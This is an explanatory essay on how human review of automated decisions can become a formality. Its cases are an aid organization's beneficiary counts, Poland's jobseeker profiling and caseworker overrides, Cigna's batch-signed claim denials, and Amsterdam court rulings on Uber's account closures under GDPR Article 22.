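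Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge, in line with Wijen's argument, that outsiders can see whether a company is consistent but find it very hard to judge whether it experiments well. They recommend that evaluators ask who has the authority to change local practices and what the company has learned from its failures. An inspector could ask the benefits office the same questions. If caseworkers have repeatedly found old addresses in the files and nobody has changed how the office checks them, the office has not learned from their careful reading.

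### The aid organization that counted toilets

A policy can also displace a goal when nobody enforces it. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2018), in *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual*, reported that staff at an international aid organization took a symbolic practice seriously even though there was no outside pressure to do so. *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, by the same three researchers, covers the same case, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

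The organization, identified only as TDO, worked on energy, food, water and poverty. Donors in rich countries had become more concerned about how charities managed their money, and the British head office introduced "beneficiary statistics," a count of the people the projects reached. In the Asia office, the count began to determine the work. Staff had previously developed small pilot projects to suit local problems. According to outside consultants, they now repeated existing projects that would add a few thousand beneficiaries. They also avoided advocacy, whose effects are hard to count and often appear years later. Counting toilets replaced the goal of better health, and the number of toilets rose with hardly any evidence that people became healthier. The director for Asia called this a success story "in the books" but a failure "for us."

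The British director who had introduced the count told the researchers that its only purpose was to give supporters a sense of the scale of the work. He knew that it could not measure a project's value, and he was frustrated that some staff had come to see it as the most important thing. The researchers interpreted this to mean that he had expected the offices to report the numbers and otherwise carry on as before. Although the case looks like ordinary means-ends decoupling, the Asia office would have served its mission better with more policy-practice decoupling.

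Wijen's mechanism does not quite fit this case, because the staff chased numbers after a misunderstanding, without an inspector or threat of punishment forcing them to. But the director may have wanted the count taken more seriously than he later said, since he described his intentions after it had caused trouble and had reason to play them down.

Ramoglou and colleagues call such unspoken expectations "the institutional game." In their example, someone tells staff that it is imperative to perform well on some metric. The speaker may believe in the metric and want staff to pursue it, or may not care what they do. He may also doubt that the metric works but still want them to pursue it. In the institutional game, he doubts that it works and expects staff to understand that they should only appear to pursue it. The game succeeds when both sides share enough background to know what the instruction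 means, which TDO's British and Asian offices apparently did not.

This complicates the idea of a policy's stated goal. Wijen defines the end as what the policy's maker intended, and by that definition TDO's count may have worked well, since it gave donors an impressive number. Bromley and colleagues define the end as the organization's core mission, which the count harmed. The gap between policy and practice also becomes uncertain, because an office that ignored the count would have broken the written policy while doing exactly what the director wanted.

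Taken too far, the argument could excuse almost any neglect, because anyone who ignores a rule can say that its maker never meant it. Outside evidence can help test that claim. The pressure to comply is probably real if the organization sets penalties for poor performance in advance or punishes people who fail to comply. The absence of penalties proves less, since a regulator may sincerely want a rule followed but lack the staff to enforce it. If caseworkers confirm refusals for years without reading them, and their manager can see how quickly they work but never objects, the problem does not lie only with the caseworkers, whether she is indifferent or silently approves.

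The researchers recommend that policymakers explain openly which practices are ceremonial and why. That would have helped at TDO, where head office could have told staff to report the numbers and otherwise ignore them. It could hardly work for a safeguard, because an agency cannot tell applicants that a caseworker checks every refusal while telling caseworkers that the check is a formality. The researchers limit their argument to accounting and auditing practices that quantify an organization's work. They exclude policies that express an ethical commitment, which they think organizations should take seriously. Human review has elements of both. An office that promises applicants a check owes them one, even if its manager silently expects otherwise, but she may be right to want her caseworkers to treat the monthly tally of signed files as a number for head office.

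## Poland's job centers: caseworkers who could change the computer's category and seldom did

Between May 2014 and June 2019, caseworkers in Poland's 340 local job centers had a task much like the one in the imaginary benefits office. A computer program sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three categories, which determined what help the person could apply for. The caseworker saw the result and could change it. In the first six months, caseworkers kept the program's category in 99.4 percent of cases.

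That number could mean that the caseworkers did not check, that they checked but had no way to find the mistakes, or that the program made hardly any. The Polish system is useful for finding out which, because much about it became public. An online newspaper published leaked documents, a lawsuit forced the labor ministry to disclose the scoring, and sociologists at the University of Warsaw surveyed and interviewed the people who worked with the program.

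### Twenty-four questions and three categories

The ministry presented the program as a way to fit help to individual needs and apply the same criteria across the country. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, add that it was also, unofficially, a way to cope with too few staff and too little money for training and subsidized jobs.

The program used the answers to 24 questions. It took eight of them from the job center's records, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. The caseworker asked the other 16 in an interview and matched what the person said to a fixed list of answers. The ministry advised caseworkers to keep this list hidden so that jobseekers could not choose the answers that suited them. Anyone who refused the interview lost the legal status of an unemployed person.

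Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant less "employment potential." Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* how the program added up the points and compared the total with two limits. People with more than 22 points went into the second category, or into the third if they had more than 59. The highest possible total was 155. Only a man could score zero, because every woman received a point for being a woman.

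Suppose a man of 55 (5 points) speaks no foreign language (7 points), has been out of work for more than two years (6 points) and says he registered mainly to get health insurance (4 points). If all his other answers score zero, he has 22 points and falls just inside the first category, for people who supposedly need the least help. If he also says he has no chance of finding work and the job center should find him a job, he gets another 7 points and moves to the second category.

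HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) gives the share of unemployed people in each category:

| Category | Points | Share | Help available | Restrictions and duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–22 | 2% | Mainly job referrals | Training or a business start-up grant only in "justified" cases |
| Second | 23–59 | 65% | Job referrals, counseling, training, internships, subsidized jobs, start-up grants | Loss of registration for refusing to cooperate |
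| Third | 60 or more | 33% | Two optional programs and outsourced services, where they existed | No access to the regular programs, but also no duty to look for work |

The year-end statistics that Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues collected for 2015 to 2019 are close to these shares, but Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, puts the second category at about 80 percent on average. The program's designers had aimed for 15, 70 and 15 percent without calculating how many people needed each kind of help. The third category turned out to be about twice as large as they had planned.

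Job centers had very little to offer most people in the third category, because few offices ran the optional programs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. According to Flaszyńska, internship referrals made up 9.9 percent of the help job centers gave people in the second category and 0.8 percent of the help they gave people in the third.

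Some jobseekers, however, wanted to be in the third category, which came with free health insurance and few demands. Once the questionnaire began to circulate online, some people gave the answers that would put them there. In the first half of 2019, 41 percent of people who registered said health insurance was their main reason for doing so. A jobseeker might therefore have been content in the wrong category, and a caseworker who waited for complaints would have missed the error.

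### Permission to disagree

A caseworker who disagreed with the program could choose another category after typing a justification into the system. The ministry's handbook advised caseworkers that they could do this when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. The ministerial regulation, *rozporzadzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2016), also allowed a job center to set the category again if the person's situation changed while the center was carrying out its plan for them, and if either the center or the jobseeker considered the change a good reason to do so. Jobseekers had no right to appeal against the category itself.

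As the Warsaw researchers describe them, these rules let caseworkers correct the program but set no procedure for checking it. This makes policy-practice decoupling harder to identify than in the benefits office, where the rules required somebody to check every refusal. A Polish caseworker who never changed a category may not have broken any rule. The clearest failure would be if a caseworker thought a category was wrong and accepted it anyway.

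The ministry was also ambivalent about how much it wanted caseworkers to intervene. It had introduced the program partly because it considered caseworkers' judgments too subjective, but it relied on those judgments to catch the program's mistakes.

### Where the figure of 0.58 percent comes from

Writers on the Polish system often cite a figure of 0.58 percent for how often caseworkers changed the computer's category. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, take it from a ministry letter to job center directors. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues trace it to a 2014 ministry report on the reasons for changing categories, which covered the system's first six months. The figure is a percentage of all the categories the program assigned in that period, including those that caseworkers had no reason to doubt.

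The figure therefore covers the launch of the system, when caseworkers had to interview everyone already registered as well as new registrants. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common later, but the rate is still below 4 percent in other figures.

Changes were also unevenly distributed across caseworkers and offices. In those first six months, 51.7 percent of the caseworkers who used the program changed no categories, and 32 percent of the job centers recorded no changes. (The 2018 article reports that 49.3 percent of caseworkers made at least one change. The two percentages add up to 101, so at least one must be slightly wrong.) An office that assigned 1,000 categories and changed them at the national rate would have recorded about six changes, with about a 3 in 1,000 chance of recording none. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain why about a third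 of the offices recorded none. Something about those offices, such as their managers or their workload, probably discouraged changes.

A 2019 survey is more informative because it covered only results that caseworkers doubted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues sampled 190 job centers and questioned one randomly chosen caseworker in each. When the program's category seemed wrong, 18 percent always changed it, 40 percent usually did, and 9 percent did so about half the time. 24 percent usually left it alone, and 9 percent never changed it.

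A third of the caseworkers admitted that they mostly left categories unchanged when they believed they were wrong. Well over half said they mostly corrected them, which is hard to reconcile with an override rate of 0.58 percent. Their answers and the low rate could both be accurate if caseworkers seldom had doubts. If they changed more than half of the results they doubted, and fewer than 4 percent of all results, they doubted fewer than 8 percent of all results. They may also have overstated how often they made corrections, or resolved some doubts without leaving a record.

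In its documents, the ministry treated the small number of corrections as a sign that the program classified people properly, and relied on the caseworkers' consent instead of properly testing whether the score measured anything. The same documents show that it knew caseworkers were avoiding corrections. In November 2014 it added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage corrections, which suggests that it wanted at least some of the program's results changed.

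### Why caseworkers held back

Many caseworkers were critical of the program but hesitated to override it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why. They concluded that the reluctance depended on the caseworkers' work setting, and that some worked around the program without openly correcting it.

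Research on human review had mostly focused on the reviewer's mind, especially automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that the reviewer's context also matters. She draws on a mixed-methods study of the Polish program to distinguish four groups of factors: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. The wider research project included the survey of 190 job centers and qualitative work in four counties, and its publications contain examples that fit each group.

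One policy factor was money. The 2014 reform paid extra to job centers whose programs led more people into work, and the centers could pass this on to staff as bonuses. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that "you have to pick raisins and invest in them," meaning the jobseekers most likely to succeed. Staff in an office run this way had little reason to look for people in the third category who belonged in the second. One caseworker considered the third category a relief. "I don't have to take care of them," she said, which left her more time for people she could help.

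Workload was an organizational factor in how seldom caseworkers changed the computer's category. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each of these caseworkers. At one understaffed office, staff saw 60 to 70 people a day and an interview took about 7 minutes. The national average was 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015, 69 percent of interviews took at most 4 minutes, or 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Many caseworkers also interviewed people in shared rooms, where a jobseeker might not want to mention an illness or a debt.

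Professionalism concerns how caseworkers understood their own role. According to HIIG, some treated the computer's answer as final, some treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted the category to what the jobseeker wanted. The same answer from the computer could therefore lead to different decisions, depending on the caseworker.

The software made it easier to accept a category than to change it, because only a change required a written justification. It also displayed a message in green that caseworkers "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system." The four groups overlap considerably here. The warning was part of the technology, but it mattered because the ministry could inspect the changes, and writing a justification was a burden mainly because caseworkers had so little time.

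These explanations make automation bias less likely to be the main cause. A caseworker who already distrusts the program may still accept its category because she has another 40 people to see that day, and training her to be more skeptical would do little good.

### Influence that left no record

Caseworkers also influenced the result before the program calculated it. Many of the questions were vague, and the list of answers did not cover everything people said. In the 2019 survey, 82 percent of caseworkers reported rewording questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61 percent reported hearing answers that were not on the list at least that often.

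The question about obstacles to finding work had more than 20 possible answers, but homelessness was not among them and there was no option for "other." A caseworker told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills if it was personal hygiene. Some caseworkers asked about related problems that were on the list, such as poor health, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third category whatever the score.

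Caseworkers often had to interpret an answer without intending to influence the category. A jobseeker might agree to a long commute if the pay was good enough, and the caseworker had to decide whether to tick the box for commuting. But caseworkers sometimes used the answers to get the category they wanted. The 55-year-old with 22 points shows how easy this could be. If he says that he might find something but that the job center will really have to do it for him, the caseworker can tick an answer worth 0 points or one worth 7. A caseworker who wants to send him on a training course has a reason to choose the 7 points, which put him in the second category. The program then assigns the category she wanted, she accepts it, and the ministry counts the case as one in which she agreed with the computer.

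Recorded overrides therefore understate the caseworkers' influence. The surveys do not show by how much, because they measure how often caseworkers reworded questions but not how often they did it to change the outcome. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) also reports that staff adjusted categories to suit jobseekers, but it repeats the account in HIIG almost word for word, so it adds no independent evidence.

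This hidden influence is a poor substitute for human review. A caseworker who picks an answer to reach a certain category is acting before the program has produced any output to review. She records no reasons for a colleague to read later, and the jobseeker cannot object because he does not see which answers she ticks. Her judgment may also be worse than the program's. The caseworkers who made sure homeless people were put in the third category excluded them from nearly all the help the job center had.

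### Two diagnoses of the same low number

An investigator would have to know what caseworkers did between seeing the category and accepting it to establish that they skipped the check. This would be clear if the system's logs showed that most of them accepted within a second or two, or if they reported never thinking about the result. The Polish evidence is less direct. Four-minute interviews left little time to reconsider the category, and a third of the surveyed caseworkers mostly accepted categories they believed were wrong. Policy-practice decoupling is a fair description of that group, even though the rules permitted corrections without requiring them. It fits the others less well, since most of them reported changing the category when they had doubts.

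To show means-ends decoupling, an investigator would have to find caseworkers who considered each result and changed the ones they thought wrong, and then show that jobseekers got no better help from those changes. The investigator could compare people whom caseworkers moved from the third category to the second with similar people who stayed in the third, and see who entered a program and who found work. The ministry's override figures can't be used for this because they record the corrections but not what happened to the jobseekers afterward.

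Careful checking would probably still have achieved little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the designers had never properly defined "employment potential" or tested whether the score measured it. The designers had repeatedly changed the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how closely the answers to a set of questions go together, but this did not make the points reflect anyone's chances of getting a job. For example, someone with no foreign language received 7 points, while someone who had been out of work for between one and two years received 2. A caseworker who doubted a category could compare it only with her own impression. Because there was no agreed right category, nobody can calculate a correction rate, the share of wrong results that caseworkers put right.

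In 2016 the ministry surveyed 327 job centers, and Flaszyńska reports that 287 considered the help listed for each category unsuitable. About 45 percent said the system did not help them direct support better. (GISWatch describes a similar figure as a share of staff, but the offices filled in the questionnaire.) A caseworker could move a person to another category but could not change the help each category offered.

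A better category also did not guarantee a place in a program. Suppose an office has 100 training places and 650 people in the second category. If its caseworkers correctly move another 100 people from the third category to the second, 750 people can apply for the same 100 places. The check would be accurate and the result probably fairer, and some places might go to people who benefit more from them, but the office would still train only 100 people.

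The evidence for the first diagnosis comes from what caseworkers reported doing, and for the second mostly from how the ministry designed the system. Both diagnoses probably apply. The ready-made justifications that the ministry added in November 2014 addressed only the first problem, because they made it quicker for caseworkers to change the program's category but gave them no better grounds for doing so.

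### The end of profiling

Pressure from outside the job centers ended the system. In 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked the ministry for the scoring rules. The ministry refused, so the foundation sued, and it won in April 2016. According to GISWatch, the foundation's campaign also helped persuade the country's Human Rights Commissioner to take the system to the Constitutional Tribunal.

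On June 6, 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that some of the provisions on profiling violated the constitution. Only a ministerial regulation listed the kinds of personal data that job centers collected for profiling, but the constitution required parliament to set them out in a statute. This objection did not depend on how carefully caseworkers checked the computer's categories, so the ruling is not evidence about the quality of their review.

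The Supreme Audit Office, which examines public spending, did object to the system's effects on people. It considered the exclusion of the third category discriminatory and concluded that the lack of support helped entrench unemployment in that group. Flaszyńska names the Tribunal's ruling and the ministry's own evaluation as the main reasons the government decided to give up profiling. Parliament abolished it in April 2019, and job centers stopped assigning categories on June 15.

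The reform kept a revised questionnaire as an optional aid for caseworkers, along with the calculation behind the scores. But it removed the categories' restrictions on help, so a caseworker could offer someone a training course without first overriding anything. The ministry also let caseworkers type in answers that were not on the list, so they could now record that a jobseeker was homeless.

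## Cigna's claim denials: doctors who signed in batches

Polish caseworkers could change the computer's category, but no rule made them check it. Many American states are stricter with health insurers and require a doctor to review a claim before the company refuses to pay on medical grounds. Doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published the article, which is based on internal company documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna disputes the account, and patients have sued the company over the alleged practice.

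### From a list of codes to a signed letter

A doctor's bill to Cigna contains codes for the procedure and the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks these codes against a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one medically necessary. If the codes match the list, the software can approve payment automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

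Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors never saw the patients' records. The claims came in batches, and a director denied a whole batch with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor described the job as "click and submit" and said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the resulting letters, with a medical director's signature. In it, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test on the grounds that it was not "medically necessary."

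Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, developed the system with his team. Until then, a nurse screened each claim and a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. It was cheaper to pay small bills without review. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test this way. In a company presentation, Cigna estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, although it had also predicted "a negative customer experience" in the presentation.

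### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, so one doctor could finish them all in two and a half 40-hour weeks. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for two months. Muney told the reporters that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Doctors may have reviewed some claims more carefully than the average suggests, but only a small share. In 100 hours, they could have spent one minute each on at most 6,000 claims, or 2 percent, and only if they spent no time on the other 294,000.

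The former doctor recalled handling 50 claims in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, which is faster than the average of 1.2 seconds. The doctor may have been speaking loosely or leaving out the time between batches, but both speeds are too fast for a doctor to read a file.

The policy called for much more. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (Kisting-Leung, Dababneh and colleagues, 2024) says Cigna's plan documents state that decisions on medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director." California's health code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues," to refuse care on these grounds. A state insurance regulation also requires a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of each claim. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, review coverage policies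 and use their expertise. Maryland's insurance regulator wrote that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with that state's law.

On the plaintiffs' account, Cigna promised that a doctor would decide, but software made the decisions and a doctor's approval made them look like medical judgments. That would be policy-practice decoupling whether or not any particular denial was wrong.

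Cigna's doctors were using a shortcut that the company had designed, whereas the Polish caseworkers had each held back on their own. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases, so their managers could see the pace. Cigna may still have believed it was following the rules. A former executive who helped conceive the program told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone," and that the legal department approved it.

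### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete," and that it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. The company says it uses software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm," to compare a doctor's codes with its published coverage policies. It also says that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is denied. Cigna adds elsewhere that other insurers use the process too.

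In a motion to dismiss the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and described PxDx as a check on whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. It pointed out that ProPublica, summarizing Muney's explanation, had written that the system identified claims that Cigna "had a right to deny." In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied the paragraph that gave the figures of 300,000 refusals and 1.2 seconds.

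Cigna's fullest description of the doctors' role is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side's lawyers summarized their case. Cigna's lawyers wrote that a medical director reviews the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and can approve the refusal if he or she agrees with it. They said the evidence would show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. They also said directors can work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflect the medical research. According to the lawyers, the refusal letters give reasons and explain how to appeal, and directors will reverse a refusal if an appeal supplies information that justifies the treatment. They added that most of Cigna's contracts with in-network doctors should protect patients from being billed for the unpaid amount.

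Several of these points have no bearing on whether a doctor reviewed the claim. Software that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but a doctor who signs without looking has skipped the review whatever the software is called. The timing matters more to patients, since a PxDx denial came after the test and so did not keep anyone from having it. But a patient may still get a bill, as van Terheyden did, and it may be large. One plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, alleges that Cigna used PxDx to refuse $36,565 in charges for monitoring during back surgery.

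The description of what directors look at matters more, because it implies a narrower policy. If directors only have to compare codes with a coverage policy, they don't need to open the patient's file, and a quick decision could comply with the review policy. A director could even consider one mismatch and apply the conclusion to 50 identical claims, if Cigna sorted its batches that way. But this review uses much the same information as the software, so the director has little chance of discovering that the list is wrong about a particular patient. This case would be closer to means-ends decoupling than to policy-practice decoupling.

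Even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong, the number of denials limits how long each review could have taken. According to the internal spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor working eight hours a day for 40 days, doing nothing else, would have had an average of 9.5 seconds for each. To show that this director spent longer, Cigna would have to show that the spreadsheet is wrong or counts something else. Former Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet's figures were total denials, and the company did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the figures.

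### What the court has decided

The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023. Six patients eventually joined it, hoping to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had refused through PxDx. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the main ruling so far, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

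At that stage, a judge mostly asks whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would amount to a breach of the law. Cigna argued that doctors operated PxDx, so a medical director did make each decision. Drozd replied that the plan's wording clearly does not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director only "pushes the button." That interpretation of the plan stands for now. He also wrote that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. He assumed that this figure, which the plaintiffs took from ProPublica, was correct and made no finding on it.

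Drozd did find that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. One of the company's medical officers declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that there were no such letters for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Kisting-Leung's two refused ultrasounds are therefore not examples of PxDx refusals, although the case bears her name.

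Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because none of the six had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abbas to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them under the federal law on employer benefit plans. Dababneh and Abbas could also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law.

The court dismissed the legal claims that depended on whether Cigna should have paid, but allowed those that depend on whether a doctor made the decision. These two questions also distinguish the two kinds of decoupling. The plaintiffs could in principle win an order changing how Cigna handles insurance claims without proving that any refusal was wrong.

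The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, and the two sides began to exchange evidence, in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 24, 2026, and lawyers had begun to question its witnesses under oath. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to ask to represent a larger class, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 15, 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. The documents may well show how long the doctors spent on each claim, but on this schedule the court is unlikely to rule on that question before 2027.

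### Why appeals cannot give the error rate

Skipping the review would not by itself mean that Cigna refused claims it was obliged to pay, and there is little public evidence on whether it did. Van Terheyden appealed because his test had confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then went to an outside reviewer, who decided that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

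The original refusal in his case fits policy-practice decoupling. But the second doctor seems to have considered his records and still reached a conclusion that the outside reviewer rejected, so a real review at the start might not have helped him.

Critics of insurers often cite a much larger body of evidence, which comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's own Medicare coverage. The health research group KFF has found that in recent years these insurers fully or partly reversed about 80 percent of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed, but that only about one refusal in ten led to an appeal. Those refusals concerned requests for approval before treatment. PxDx, by contrast, deals with bills for treatment that has already taken place, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case belonged to employers' plans.

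Even a reversal rate for PxDx itself would not give the share of all refusals that were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 appeals succeed. If all 100 appeals were decided correctly, at least 80 refusals were wrong, or 8 percent of the total. Nobody has reviewed the other 900 again, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 8 percent, if all of those were right, to 98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

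With fewer appeals, the range is wider still. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, the error rate could be anywhere from 4 to 99 percent. (Kisting-Leung and colleagues put the appeal rate at roughly 0.2 percent, but they took that number from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which is a different population again.)

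Appealed refusals are also unlikely to be typical. A patient with a strong case and a helpful doctor has more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among refusals that weren't appealed. But the PxDx list concentrates on tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars, and former Cigna employees said that many patients pay such a bill to avoid the trouble of an appeal, which could leave many wrong refusals uncorrected.

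A reversal on appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the appeal may include a record that the reviewer never had. An insurer can also uphold a wrong refusal, as Cigna did in van Terheyden's first appeal if the outside reviewer was right. A sound estimate of the error rate would require independent doctors to examine a random sample of all PxDx refusals with the patients' full records.

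### What the time per case proves

Nobody can open a file, read the records and compare them with a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds, or in 9.5. If ProPublica's figures are right, Cigna's doctors did not carry out the review that regulators described. We can conclude this without knowing what the doctors were thinking. The Polish evidence was weaker on this point, because a caseworker could have reconsidered the computer's category during a four-minute interview, though this was unlikely.

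Time is much less useful for proving that a review did take place. If the records showed five minutes per claim, the doctors might have read the files or left them open while doing something else. A regulator who imposed a minimum time would therefore need other measures, such as a test with known errors, to find out whether anyone was checking.

The figures also don't show whether more time would have changed the decisions. If Cigna had a right to refuse every mismatched claim, a doctor who spent five minutes on each would have signed the same letters. The result might be similar if the doctors lacked the information to recognize a mistake. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims routed for denial did not include even basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. A conscientious doctor who had only those claims would be much like the caseworkers in the benefits office who read every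 file but see only the information the software had.

Drozd suggested that requiring physician review would likely lead insurers to pay more claims. He cited the allegation that PxDx allowed Cigna to refuse claims it had previously paid. But Cigna had been paying at least some of those claims without review, so the earlier payments do not show that a doctor would have approved the claims.

The requirement may also protect patients by making refusals expensive. Cigna expected to save about $135 each time it refused the nerve test, while an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars. If every refusal had needed that review, Cigna would probably have continued to pay for the test, and patients would have been better off even if the doctors never corrected a mistake.

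## Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam: how the wording of a rule decides which gap it has

Cigna and its patients disagree about what its doctors did and about what the words "by a Medical Director" required of them. Judges in Amsterdam had to interpret a similar phrase in a dispute between ride-hailing companies and their drivers. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then a person can ask for a human to intervene.

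On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software had made decisions about them. In one of the two Uber cases, the company had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the outcome depended on whether its staff had really taken part in the decision.

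### One procedure, two verdicts

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, Uber told each driver that the closure was final, and three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. Uber argued that software only took the first step, checking for fraud with dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. Its internal protocols required them to analyze facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of an earlier ruling in the same case, adds that the two employees had to agree.

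In that earlier ruling, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's defense. As the law firm De Clercq reports, the judges concluded from Uber's explanation that the closures had followed "meaningful human intervention."

The appeal court considered the same procedure and found it insufficient for three of the four drivers. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team worked in Krakow, and Uber gave no examples or numbers of cases in which it had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act."

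The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed the driver in person before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The district court had relied on Uber's description of its policy, but the appeal court wanted evidence of the practice. Evidence of practice is what's needed to detect policy-practice decoupling, but the ruling doesn't prove that the employees in Krakow rubber-stamped the software's findings. They may have spent hours on each file without leaving a record that Uber could or would show the judges. Without such records, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an organization reviews anything. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, had a similar problem. In its response to the country's data protection regulator, it summarized one of the regulator's concerns: human intervention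 was not always meaningful, or the authority had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

The interview is also imperfect evidence, because it shows that the fourth driver had a hearing, but an interviewer could listen politely and then confirm what the software had found. An investigator who carefully checked trip records without calling the driver might reach a more accurate decision and still look worse in court. The case also does not show whether the fraud accusations were correct, since it concerned the drivers' right to information.

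### Why a company benefits from having a human in the process

The drivers asked Uber to explain the logic behind its decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three rulings, explains that the court limited the right to such an explanation to solely automated decisions. The claim therefore depended on the finding about the risk team. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused to inform the three drivers whom nobody had contacted, but it did not find this for the fourth.

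This gives companies a reason to put a person into the process, because this provision doesn't require them to explain the software's logic if a court accepts that the person's involvement was real. Metikoš criticizes the narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

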